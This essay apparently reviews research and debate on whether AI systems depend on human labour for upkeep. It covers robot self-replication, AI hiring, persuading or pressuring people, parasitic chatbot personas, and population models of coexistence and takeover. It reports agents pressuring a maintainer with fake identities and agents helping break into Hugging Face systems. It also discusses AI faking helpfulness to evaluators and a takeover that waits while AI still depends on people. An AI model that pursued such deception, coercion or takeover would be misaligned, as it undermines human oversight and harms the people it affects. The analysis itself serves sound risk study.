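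Collier also pointed out that the incentive is weaker further up the supply chain, where many small suppliers make components that few people think about. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and history together from broad training, so nobody would have to automate each supplier separately.

In data centres, software can already restart a job after a hardware failure, but technicians still repair the machines. Lee expects this division of labour to persist. For most factory tasks, a simple fixed robot is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid, and can do 90% of the job if a person brings it the parts. Shipment figures fit his account so far, with factories installing hundreds of thousands of fixed robots a year and only a few thousand humanoids, although the gap could also exist because humanoids are new.

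### Robots that build robots

The calculation above assumes that output keeps doubling, without explaining what would drive it. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, propose that robots could eventually build the factories that build more robots. They describe three stages:

- AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
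- Robots replace the workers. With current physical technology, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year.
- Tiny machines that assemble things from atoms and molecules copy themselves in days or weeks.

In the first stage, AI still depends completely on human manual labor, even if people no longer decide what to make. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set.

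Binder reached a similar figure for the second stage from the US government's input–output tables. These record what 402 industries buy from one another, and companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns. From these tables he calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if labour were unlimited and all output went into expansion.

A hypothetical sector with only one product owns $100 of machines and buildings. Each year, after replacing what wears out, it makes another $70 worth. If it puts all of this to use immediately, it grows at a per-capita rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year. Nobody would expand this fast today, because there would be no workers for the new factories.

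Binder's full calculation also gives a doubling time of about a year. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years. It would be 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output. Growth would be slower at first. Even with AI that could do any job, electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

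The calculation also weakens Lee's point about durability. Robots and chips would be such a small part of this economy's output that making them ten times as expensive would barely slow its growth. An automated economy could therefore afford robots that last six months instead of five years, since they cost at most ten times as much to keep in service. Robots that last only a week could still be a serious problem.

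But Binder's estimate takes as given what Cotra and Lee disagree about. He assumes AI that can do the work of skilled people, argues that it could therefore operate robots, and says that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His tables show how fast automated industry could grow, but not when it could begin.

Raw materials seem unlikely to stop this growth altogether. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, so he expects even large increases in its cost to have little effect. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several-fold. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could replace coal and gas if people also decided against burning more of them, with a doubling time nearer two years. However, these averages can hide shortages of particular materials. Gallium is a tiny part of the economy, but extra steel can't replace it in chips that require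 it, and a new refinery takes time to open however little the metal costs.

Binder expects regulation to slow the growth without stopping it, because a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Her reasons apply better to AI companies, which face few rules and like new technology, than to mines and power grids. Governments have begun to restrict robots. In July 2026 the US communications regulator announced that it was adding foreign-made advanced robotic equipment to a list of restricted products. Such rules could divide the industry between countries and make each robot more expensive, but they give American companies a reason to make their own.

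The last unautomated tasks are a harder problem for self-sufficiency than for growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, they could move from the other 19 to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. By then, he thinks, someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks. Until that happened, the larger economy would still stop if the people disappeared. Lee could therefore be right about self-sufficiency even if Binder's estimate of growth is correct.

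AI systems might also avoid this route. Cotra can imagine very capable systems directing laboratory research that produces small, self-copying, partly biological machines. Counting robots can't test this part of her forecast. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* notes that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain, and imagines using similar creatures to build larger biological robots. Living things show that fast copying is physically possible, but nobody knows how to design one that can build a chip factory. Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere close to making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks such technology could take decades, while Cotra finds it hard to give the possibility a very low probability.

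### What to look for by 2028

Cotra and Lee agree on many of the signs to watch, including how many humanoids companies make and how capable they are. Cotra also wants a graph of progress in robot hands, and would expect the robot route to take longer if robots got no better at coping with small disturbances in their surroundings. Lee cares most about cost and repair. He says a rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoids would show he was wrong even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

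The table restates these signs as observations someone could make in 2028. The shipment figures start from 50,000 in 2026 and double every year in one column and every two years in the other.

| Observation | Favours Cotra | Favours Lee |
|---|---|---|
| humanoids shipped in 2028 | about 200,000 or more | about 100,000 or fewer |
| main customers | factories and warehouses that reorder after trials | entertainers, universities and data collectors |
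| unexpected problems | the robot's own software solves them | a remote operator takes over |
| upkeep | months of work between repairs, some of them done by robots | frequent repairs by technicians |
| chip plants, mines and power plants | fewer maintenance workers for the same output | routine work automated, but as many maintenance workers as before |

Shipments are the easiest of these to count, but also to misread, because a government programme or a fashion for robot shows could produce 200,000 sales. A manufacturer's video isn't enough to answer the questions about upkeep and control. An independent observer would have to watch ordinary robots at work for several months and record every repair and every time a person took over.

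Cotra and Lee would interpret a boom in specialized robots differently. Cotra would see any increase in automation as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential for carrying parts to the machines and mending them. The headcount Cotra wants for the whole supply chain would be a fairer test than counting either kind of robot.

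## Could AI systems keep people working for them?

People maintain AI hardware today because companies pay them. If those companies stopped paying, an AI system without capable robots would need its own way to keep people working. It could pay them, persuade them, rely on their attachment to it or threaten them.

### Payment

Paying people comes closest to mutualism, because the worker gains too. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hire people for errands such as collecting a parcel or inspecting a shop. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a joke. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page doesn't show how many jobs have been completed.

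The listings suggest much less activity than the profiles do. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings visible on 20 February. Requesters had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those had no record of anyone filling the job. About a third of the listings were posted through software connections rather than the ordinary website. AI agents would normally post that way, but people can too. Workers had sent nearly 51,000 applications. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

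In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) found 981 listings, all but one of them on RentAHuman, and judged that 779 advertised real tasks. Nearly half of these required action in the physical world. RentAHuman labelled 676 as posted by humans and 72 as posted by agents or bots. AI agents may have posted more than 72, because in February the site had labelled almost everything "human", including every listing that came through software. More than half of the listings had been cancelled by 31 May, and these counts of advertisements don't show whether anyone did the work.

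Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents run businesses, provides better evidence of hiring. It rented a shop in San Francisco and, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that another agent recruited a barista for a café in much the same way. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes staff greeting customers and restocking shelves. Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

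Luna chose the staff, but they formally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. blooloop reports that the company also signed the lease, then let Luna choose the products, prices and opening hours. Even a profitable AI system would need someone to sign its leases and employ its staff. It would also need a steady income. Keeping one person on hand day and night at $30 an hour costs about $5,000 a week. At that rate, Luna's whole budget would last about 20 weeks, even if none of it went on spare parts.

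### Persuasion

An AI system with no money could try asking for help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

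| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points, measured against its results in the same study, though the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

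The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without these limits, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Persuaders who made more factual claims shifted opinions further, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

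Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The experiments are strong evidence that AI can change what people think and do in a short text conversation. But giving away pennies that a researcher has just handed over is much less demanding than working night shifts in a data centre. Because the effect fades, a system that relied on persuasion would have to keep persuading people, although more conversation takes an AI little effort. The researchers also chose the AI's goals and told it what strategy to use, so the results show what it can do when instructed but provide little evidence of what it would attempt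 by itself.

### Attachment and threats

People who grow fond of an AI system may act on its behalf without much persuasion. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who experienced this as the death of a friend or lover. They campaigned for the model's return, and OpenAI restored it within days, but removed it again in February 2026.

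The company may have encouraged this attachment. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post drafted partly with AI, claims that OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after its safety team had flagged it as too flattering. It also claims that people who tested this version came back more often. Whatever caused the attachment, the users had real influence, but they exerted it by pressuring the company that ran the model, which had its own commercial reasons to keep them happy. Lopez suspects that GPT-4o's return was more than luck, but there is no good evidence that the model organized the campaign.

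AI systems might also use threats to keep people working for them. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in a test had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. Fake identities could make one system look like several people who all want the same thing. But briefly pressuring someone is very different from keeping them at work for years. The person can tell a colleague, call the police or stop replying, so the system would need a threat that still worked after others knew about it.

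### Personas that spread through their users

Some users defend an AI and also spread its text. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found people posting on behalf of "personas", characters a chatbot had taken on while talking to them. The personas wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Most had first appeared in GPT-4o, and they became common in April 2025. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

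A typical user first posted a manifesto by the persona, and later let it write nearly all their comments. Many users then shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. They also made "spores", collections of text that let a user re-create a particular persona, sometimes in another company's model.

Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it replicates in this way and harms its user. *Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. For the comparison to hold, the behaviour should help the persona spread, new copies should inherit variations from old ones, and the user should end up worse off.

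The behaviour probably helps personas spread. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced the right kind of persona. But nobody has measured whether each persona leads, on average, to more than one new one, as a parasite must to persist. The timing also fits a common source. Cases surged after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in late March 2025 and declined when the company withdrew the model in August. Users may have met similar personas because they used the same model, rather than because the personas spread between users. Researchers could test this by finding out how many users had read a seed before their own persona appeared.

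There is some evidence of inheritance. Seeds and spores vary, and people copy them. A commenter on Lopez's post reported using one short text to bring back the same persona in models from several companies. But personas could also resemble each other because the models learned from much the same books and websites. Another commenter noted that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had shown a similar mystical streak, although its training data probably predated the spiral personas. To demonstrate natural selection, someone would have to follow many seeds as people copied them, and show that changes in the wording persisted and affected how often people passed the seeds on.

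Some users are harmed. One commenter described an episode of delusions that lasted from April to late June. Lopez thinks most of the personas are harmful, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs, but she also found benign cases and says the effects range from preventing suicide to causing it. She bases her claim that most are harmful on her impression of public posts, with no comparison group. The claim would be more convincing if these users fared worse than people who used chatbots as heavily but had no such persona. Whether a user is harmed also depends on the baseline, as it did for ants and plants. Someone might be better off than with no chatbot but worse off than if they used it less.

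### Simpler explanations

Chatbots often develop whatever ideas users bring, and companies have a reason to train them to keep people talking. One commenter compared the model to a convex mirror that amplifies a person's half-formed ideas. Lopez's own observations partly support this. For example, the personas that rejected the spiral talk seemed to be echoing users who rejected it.

On this account, the company gains from the user's attention, and the persona is a by-product. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks makes a similar point about social media in an article republished by Worldcrunch. He suggests that the platforms began as a useful way to keep in touch and became parasitic when they took up time users needed for sleep and other people. He presents his ideas about AI as speculation.

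Mirroring and training for engagement could explain most of what Lopez saw without assuming the personas have aims. These explanations don't rule out parasitism, because a parasite doesn't need aims either. People pass on chain letters, which have none. But the explanations do weaken Lopez's suggestion that the personas may reveal what AI systems want. An experimenter could give the same seed to chatbots talking with enthusiasts and with people who dislike mysticism, then count how often each persona urges the user to post its text. If the personas did so equally often with both groups, mirroring could not be the whole explanation.

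Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, define parasitism by the flow of information. They simulated one user, one machine and their surroundings, each with two possible states. The user, for instance, knew a task either well or poorly. In one simulation, they set the machine's influence on the user close to zero, so the user learned almost nothing from the machine while strongly influencing it. They call this parasitic behaviour. The simulation therefore shows what such a relationship would look like in the data, but not whether anyone has one with ChatGPT.

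One-way learning is commensalism rather than parasitism if the user loses nothing, which is possible because copying information doesn't use it up. However, Hu-Bolz and Stovold describe a possible loss, in which people who keep asking the machine become worse at finding things out for themselves. They plan to calibrate the model with studies of real users, which would be more informative if those studies also measured this loss.

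### From influence to upkeep

AI systems have influenced some people's opinions, spending and use of time, but none of these cases shows a system using that influence to secure its own electricity, repairs or replacement chips. Luna's staff serve customers, and the donors gave to a children's charity. People who spread seeds make more copies of a text but don't add servers to run it on.

GPT-4o came closest. Its admirers helped keep it available for another six months, but OpenAI made that decision and later reversed it. To secure its own upkeep, a system would have to influence the people who can enter the data centre, order parts and pay the electricity bill, even after its owner had decided to switch it off. Cotra guesses that a few thousand people might eventually be enough, which makes this easier to imagine, but they would still have to be the right people in the right places, and stay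 for years.

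## Would AI's need for people stabilize coexistence or only delay displacement?

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from a remark Samuel Butler made in 1863. He thought it reasonable to expect kindness from machines, because they would depend on people as people depend on "the lower animals". People's treatment of cattle shows that dependence does not guarantee kindness, but the growth equation can show whether it would at least keep people alive.

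### A model of people and AI

Let H be the number of people and N the number of AI systems, on an arbitrary scale where people alone settle at 100:

growth per head of AI = −0.1 + A + 0.5·H/(100 + H) − 0.001·N

growth per head of people = 0.1 − 0.001·N − 0.001·H

AI has the same parameter values as the obligate species in the earlier examples, and A is the growth that robots make possible without human labour. Each AI system lowers human growth by the same amount as one more person would, perhaps by using land and electricity.

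At first there are no capable robots, so A is zero. The human population stops growing when the two populations total 100. Substituting N = 100 − H into the AI equation gives H² + 400·H − 20,000 = 0. The positive solution is about 45 people, which leaves about 55 AI systems.

This equilibrium is stable. If AI grows beyond 55, people decline, AI then declines too because it has less human help, and people recover. The numbers swing back and forth, but the swings shrink to about a third of their size in 20 years. Even if each AI system did ten times as much harm, people would settle at 27 rather than die out, because AI can't grow with fewer than 25 people.

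Robots remove this limit, as a supply of other hosts did for the fluke that manipulates killifish. The last two columns of the table show the results of changing one sign, so that each AI system adds 0.001 to human growth instead of subtracting it.

| A | People, if AI harms them | AI | People, if AI helps them | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 55 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 69 | 461 | 361 |
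| 0.10 | 19 | 81 | 519 | 419 |
| 0.15 | 9 | 91 | 576 | 476 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 100 | 632 | 532 |

AI becomes self-sufficient at A = 0.1, but 19 people can still survive alongside it despite the harm it does. The human population falls to zero at A = 0.2, when robots alone can sustain 100 AI systems. If each system did half as much harm, people would last until A = 0.3.

If A rises by 0.02 a year, it reaches 0.2 in ten years. People last longer than that because populations take time to respond. The population barely changes before AI becomes self-sufficient after five years, falling only from 45 to 44. It is 38 after ten years and, if A keeps rising, about 10 after 20 years and less than one after 29.

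Helpful AI coexists with people at any value of A. The numbers in that half of the table are unrealistically high because the benefit never levels off. If the benefit had a ceiling of 0.1 and reached half of that at 100 AI systems, people would still persist, settling at a population between 168 and 200.

In this model, AI's dependence on people determines how soon the end state arrives. The end state itself depends on whether AI's effect on people is positive or negative. Most arguments about coexistence concern how long A will stay low, or what could make that effect positive and keep it positive.

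### Could people stay necessary?

Lee, in a debate with Cotra, expects people and robots to complement each other for a long time, and expects that AI would need tens of millions of people even if it made all the high-level decisions.

Suppose A rises steadily, reaching 0.1 in 50 years, Lee's median date for self-sufficiency, and 0.2 in a century. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency within ten years is more likely than not. If it takes ten years, people have 20 years. If A stops at 0.08, AI never becomes self-sufficient and the human population settles at 24. Lasting complementarity would therefore prevent extinction but not a steep decline, if AI remained harmful. Lee's picture is more hopeful because people who work beside robots would presumably be paid.

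AI might also keep people for a service it seldom needs. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that would destroy every AI system unless people repaired it. Keeping a repair crew would then be worth about one percentage point of annual growth. An AI might even keep people without knowing what it would need them for, since it can't bring them back once they are gone.

But this is a reason to keep a crew, not eight billion people. It also weakens as robots learn to make repairs. Bees benefit from people's need for pollination, but that need would not reliably protect them if a machine could pollinate more cheaply.

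AI might also hold back to avoid conflict, since attacking people would invite retaliation and it might do better to leave them alone. Greater capability would make both attack and avoidance easier, so it wouldn't necessarily favor either. But AI could still harm people without attacking them, just as people have driven rainforest species extinct without any wish to harm them. In the model, AI lowers human growth merely by using up room.

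### What would make helping people pay?

Lo and Zhao ask when natural selection would favour AI that helps people. AI systems of the same family share software and equipment, so one failure can strike all of them at once, and people then decide which to restore. In the model, a system can spend a share c of its resources on helping people or spend everything on making copies. If people restore only the helpful ones and never misjudge them, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

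helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)·R

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, and R is AI's own capacity to recover divided by the capacity people provide. Negative results count as zero. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the helpful share is 20% when AI can't recover by itself, and it falls to zero when R reaches about 0.2. AI can therefore lose its incentive to help while people still provide most of the repairs.

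If people restore AI systems equally often whether or not those systems help them, selection favours systems that give no help, however much AI needs people. Helpful systems use up their own resources, while their rivals share the benefit of a thriving human population. Legumes solve a similar problem by supplying less to root nodules that fix little nitrogen.

Lo and Zhao also find that AI that can't recover by itself can't drive people extinct if people's capacity to restore it falls with their numbers. In one simulation, the helpful share was 20%, below the 32% people needed to keep growing alongside abundant AI. People declined, AI collapsed for lack of repairs, people recovered, and AI grew again. This is the same brake as in the simpler model, but with larger swings.

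When AI could recover without people, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. Early failures favoured people because they slowed AI's growth while the human population, and with it the value of human help, was rising. Lo and Zhao chose the parameters for illustration and regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions, so the 52% is not a forecast.

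AI would benefit more directly from people's success if the two reproduced together. An AI system that could spread only from parent to child, like a symbiont that insects inherit, would multiply only if families did. Lo and Zhao cite work by Rainey and Hochberg on whether humans and AI could undergo a "major transition", a change in which separate organisms begin to reproduce as one. Current AI systems don't spread this way. A company can run more copies of a model whether or not its users have children, and users can switch to another company's model.

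Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, looks to institutions instead. Under "governed mutualism", people and AI exchange services while audits, staged releases, legal appeals and the ability to reverse decisions keep the exchange fair. Chakraborty simulated the average levels of human viability, AI development, governance and conflict:

| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
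|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| none | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

The coexistence index is high when people, AI and governance all do well and conflict is low. The domination index measures AI's advantage over people and governance. Of 1,225 combinations of starting conditions, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit. Domination mostly occurred when AI was highly developed at the start, which suggests that governance introduced late might fail.

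The parameters set how much each side helps the other, how strongly an imbalance between them causes conflict, how quickly governance recovers and how heavily it restrains AI. Chakraborty explains what these parameters do but does not list their values, and says they are not estimates of real conditions. The index includes governance as part of coexistence, so removing governance was bound to lower the score, although people also fared badly in that run.

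The formal theory behind the simulation is also limited because it has people and AI both move towards a higher value of one shared score. A small increase in AI must therefore affect people exactly as a small increase in people affects AI, which rules out parasitism. The simulation avoids this restriction by setting the two benefits separately. It provides reasonable support for the idea that governance could keep AI's effect positive, but it assumes working institutions and doesn't show how people would keep them working.

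### Taking control before self-sufficiency

AI has a reason not to kill everyone while it still needs people to maintain it, but Cotra doesn't conclude that this makes people safe. She thinks AI systems might control the world while people still do essential physical work, and might manipulate or force people into building whatever the systems lack. In the model, dependence keeps at least 25 people alive when A is zero but doesn't guarantee their freedom.

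In his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that such a takeover could happen even if each AI were no more capable than a person working remotely. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equivalent to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and win human allies, who would provide the property and equipment that software can't own.

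Karnofsky's argument shows that AI systems' lack of bodies might not prevent a takeover, because people have bodies and some would cooperate. However, he assumes from the start that AI systems all over the world are coordinating against humanity, and leaves for later whether they would want to. He admits that a takeover would be harder while people could still switch off the servers. The AI systems would have to get past that stage before enough people noticed and responded.

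*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* puts more weight on this vulnerable period. It describes a scenario in which an AI takes over one country and builds a robot economy there. Until that economy can run without people, outsiders can attack the AI's data centres or cut off their electricity, and rival AI systems can take over other countries. The essay also accepts that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people.

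The essay suggests that construction might take about a year, but the robot economy would have to grow as large as the world's. A country with a twentieth of world output would need more than four doublings to reach that size. Binder calculated that fully automated industry would double about once a year, so this would take over four years. Hiding such a large building programme for that long would be difficult, which makes the plan less plausible. Secrecy would matter much less if other countries wanted the robots and helped to build them.

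Cotra suggests watching for attempts by AI systems to become more self-sufficient, since a system planning a takeover would have to make them. But companies are automating the same work for profit, so these attempts could be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial automation. She also expects a period when nobody knows whether the few people still involved are essential, and warns against waiting for certainty before taking precautions.

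### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people's interests because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without human work. People can buy things mainly because someone needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP.

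If AI did the work more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Wages would disappear, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy, which would make the change harder to reverse. Firms and workers might stop investing in human skills before AI could replace those skills, because they expected it to.

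In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain wealthy through investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI outbids people for land, energy and materials until they can't afford basic necessities.

This argument challenges the division between timing and end state because it makes AI's effect on people depend on A. Suppose each AI system adds 0.001 to human growth when A is zero, has no effect when A is 0.1 and subtracts 0.001 when A is 0.2, with a linear change in between. The human population then settles at 400, 254, 100, 25 and 0 for the five values of A in the table. It is as large at the first value as with helpful AI, and it disappears at the same value as with harmful AI. In this version, dependence keeps AI's effect positive, so losing that dependence changes the end state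 as well as the timing. Prosperity in the early years would therefore be weak evidence of a good outcome.

It is unclear how closely the two are linked in reality. Few employers need pensioners' work, but pensioners still receive an income because they have savings and a legal right to it. Laws and ownership might protect everyone in the same way. But today's pensioners live among workers who vote, pay taxes and expect to retire, and nobody has tested these arrangements in a society where hardly anyone works. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A pause in progress would hold A steady and might give governments time to replace wages with some other claim on income.

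### One population or many?

The model treats AI as one population, but it is unclear whether AI systems would act as one. With A at zero, harmful AI settles at 55. If every system stopped harming people, people would return to 100 and AI would reach 150. If this restraint reduced each system's growth by 0.01, AI would still reach 140. A planner in charge of all AI systems would therefore have good reason to protect people.

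Competing AI systems would not give up the 0.01, because a family of systems that did would grow more slowly than its rivals, while all of them gained from the larger human population. Lo and Zhao solve this problem by having people reward the helpful systems. Competition could also help people, because rivals might expose one another or prevent any one of them from taking over. Unity would make both restraint and takeover easier, and which effect matters more depends on the united AI's goals.

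There is some evidence that AI systems coordinate. Lo and Zhao cite an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is strong evidence that AI systems can act together without permission, but weaker evidence about rival companies' systems, because these agents came from one company and were in the same evaluation.

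### Would AI plan for independence?

AI in the model responds only to current numbers. An AI that expected A to reach 0.2 could do better by investing in robots and treating people well while it still needed them. Karnofsky expects hostile systems to behave well most of the time, just as rebels avoid isolated attacks until they have a chance of winning. Good behaviour while AI depended on people would then be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

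Selection could have much the same effect without any planning. In one version of Lo and Zhao's model, AI can put resources into its own capacity to recover instead of into helping people. As that investment becomes more productive, the share of resources that goes to people drops suddenly rather than gradually. Selection favours no help at all once a unit of resources gives the AI more protection through its own equipment than through human gratitude.

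Supervision can also favour AI that only appears helpful. Lo and Zhao give an example in which evaluators misjudge 10% of systems, helping people reduces a system's growth by 10% and faking help reduces it by 15%. Lo and Zhao assume that fakes always pass. Evaluators cut the growth of systems they judge unhelpful. Genuine helpers grow fastest only if that cut is between about 12% and about 56%. With a smaller cut, systems that ignore people grow fastest. With a larger one, fakes do, because evaluators sometimes punish genuine helpers by mistake.

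Even genuinely helpful AI might not stay that way once supervision ended. If helping reduced growth by 5% per AI generation and brought no reward, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value after 50 generations, which could fit into one human generation. The change would be much slower if people still gave helpful systems some advantage.

### Could people withhold their labour?

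People in the model always provide their services, but real people can strike. With 45 people and A at zero, AI would head for extinction if more than about 44% of them went on strike, leaving fewer than 25 still working for it. At A = 0.05, 64% of the remaining 31 people would have to strike. At A = 0.15, 50 AI systems would remain even if everyone went on strike, so people would have to organize early for a strike to be decisive.

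Some workers matter far more than others. A data centre, for example, needs power-plant operators much more urgently than miners. A small group of essential workers can act quickly, but it is easier to pay, threaten or replace than a large one. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage when employers have AI as an alternative.

Lee doesn't think people would accept orders from an AI through earpieces, and hopes they wouldn't. They may well refuse if an AI ruled openly, but people paid a wage by an ordinary company might never see a reason to refuse.

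Checking which AI systems deserve support takes effort, and everyone gains if some people do it. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check die out if others get the full benefit without checking. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it. The free-rider problem is real, but the model assumes people inherit the habit from their parents, whereas governments could spread it far faster by paying inspectors from taxes.

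The outcome of a conflict over labour might also depend on which side better anticipates the other. Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, proposes that this affects the balance of power in a relationship and its stability. People have usually understood the animals they domesticated better than the animals understood them. AI might instead understand people better than they understand it, and an AI that saw a strike coming could store spare parts or hire other workers. This is a hypothesis, and no one has yet measured how much prediction matters.

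### If people come to need AI first

So far people could live without AI. That could change if they let AI run farms, hospitals and power grids and lost the skills to do so themselves. Suppose the human growth rate without AI falls from 0.1 to −0.05, each AI system adds 0.001 to it, and robots are still incapable, so A is zero. The two populations are now obligate partners. They can settle at 150 people and 200 AI systems, but there is a saddle point at 100 people and 150 AI systems, so a large enough loss on either side can make both collapse.

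A strike would then endanger the strikers. If people withheld their labour until AI fell well below 150, their own numbers could fall too far for either population to recover. AI would have the same reason to avoid a conflict, but only until robots could replace people. After that, people would still need AI, but it would no longer need them. If its effect on them then turned negative, they would have no growth of their own to offset the harm.

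As with Jeon's amoebae and their bacteria, people could come to depend on AI without being better off for it. People who could no longer farm without AI would suffer greatly if they lost it, even if they had been eating no better than their grandparents did.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could spread through society, take over paid work and leave people unable to afford what they need, with no single system or event responsible. The paper doesn't measure how far this has already happened. One could test for dependence by switching off the AI in a hospital or power grid for a day and recording which tasks the staff could still do. The number of people who use AI is a much weaker measure, because people may use a service they could manage without.

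### Strategy, law and ownership

The model leaves out choices that could change the outcome. People in it can't make agreements, and AI systems can't bargain, deceive, keep a promise or fight one another. A war between AI systems could damage the power grids and farms that people rely on, even if neither side meant to harm people.

Companies, not AI systems, decide how many AI systems there are, within limits that governments could set. If a law capped AI at 50 in the harmful version of the model, the human population would settle at 50 whatever the value of A, so harmful AI would not have to lead to extinction. But someone would have to enforce the cap after AI had become self-sufficient, when many companies would gain by breaking it.

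Ownership matters because AI can help some people and harm others. The same system may make a shareholder richer and put a driver out of work, but the model uses a single number for AI's effect on both. It also measures harm and benefit by the effect on population growth, and people tend to have fewer children as they become richer. The model could therefore count AI as harmful if it made everyone comfortable and as helpful if it kept a large population under its control.
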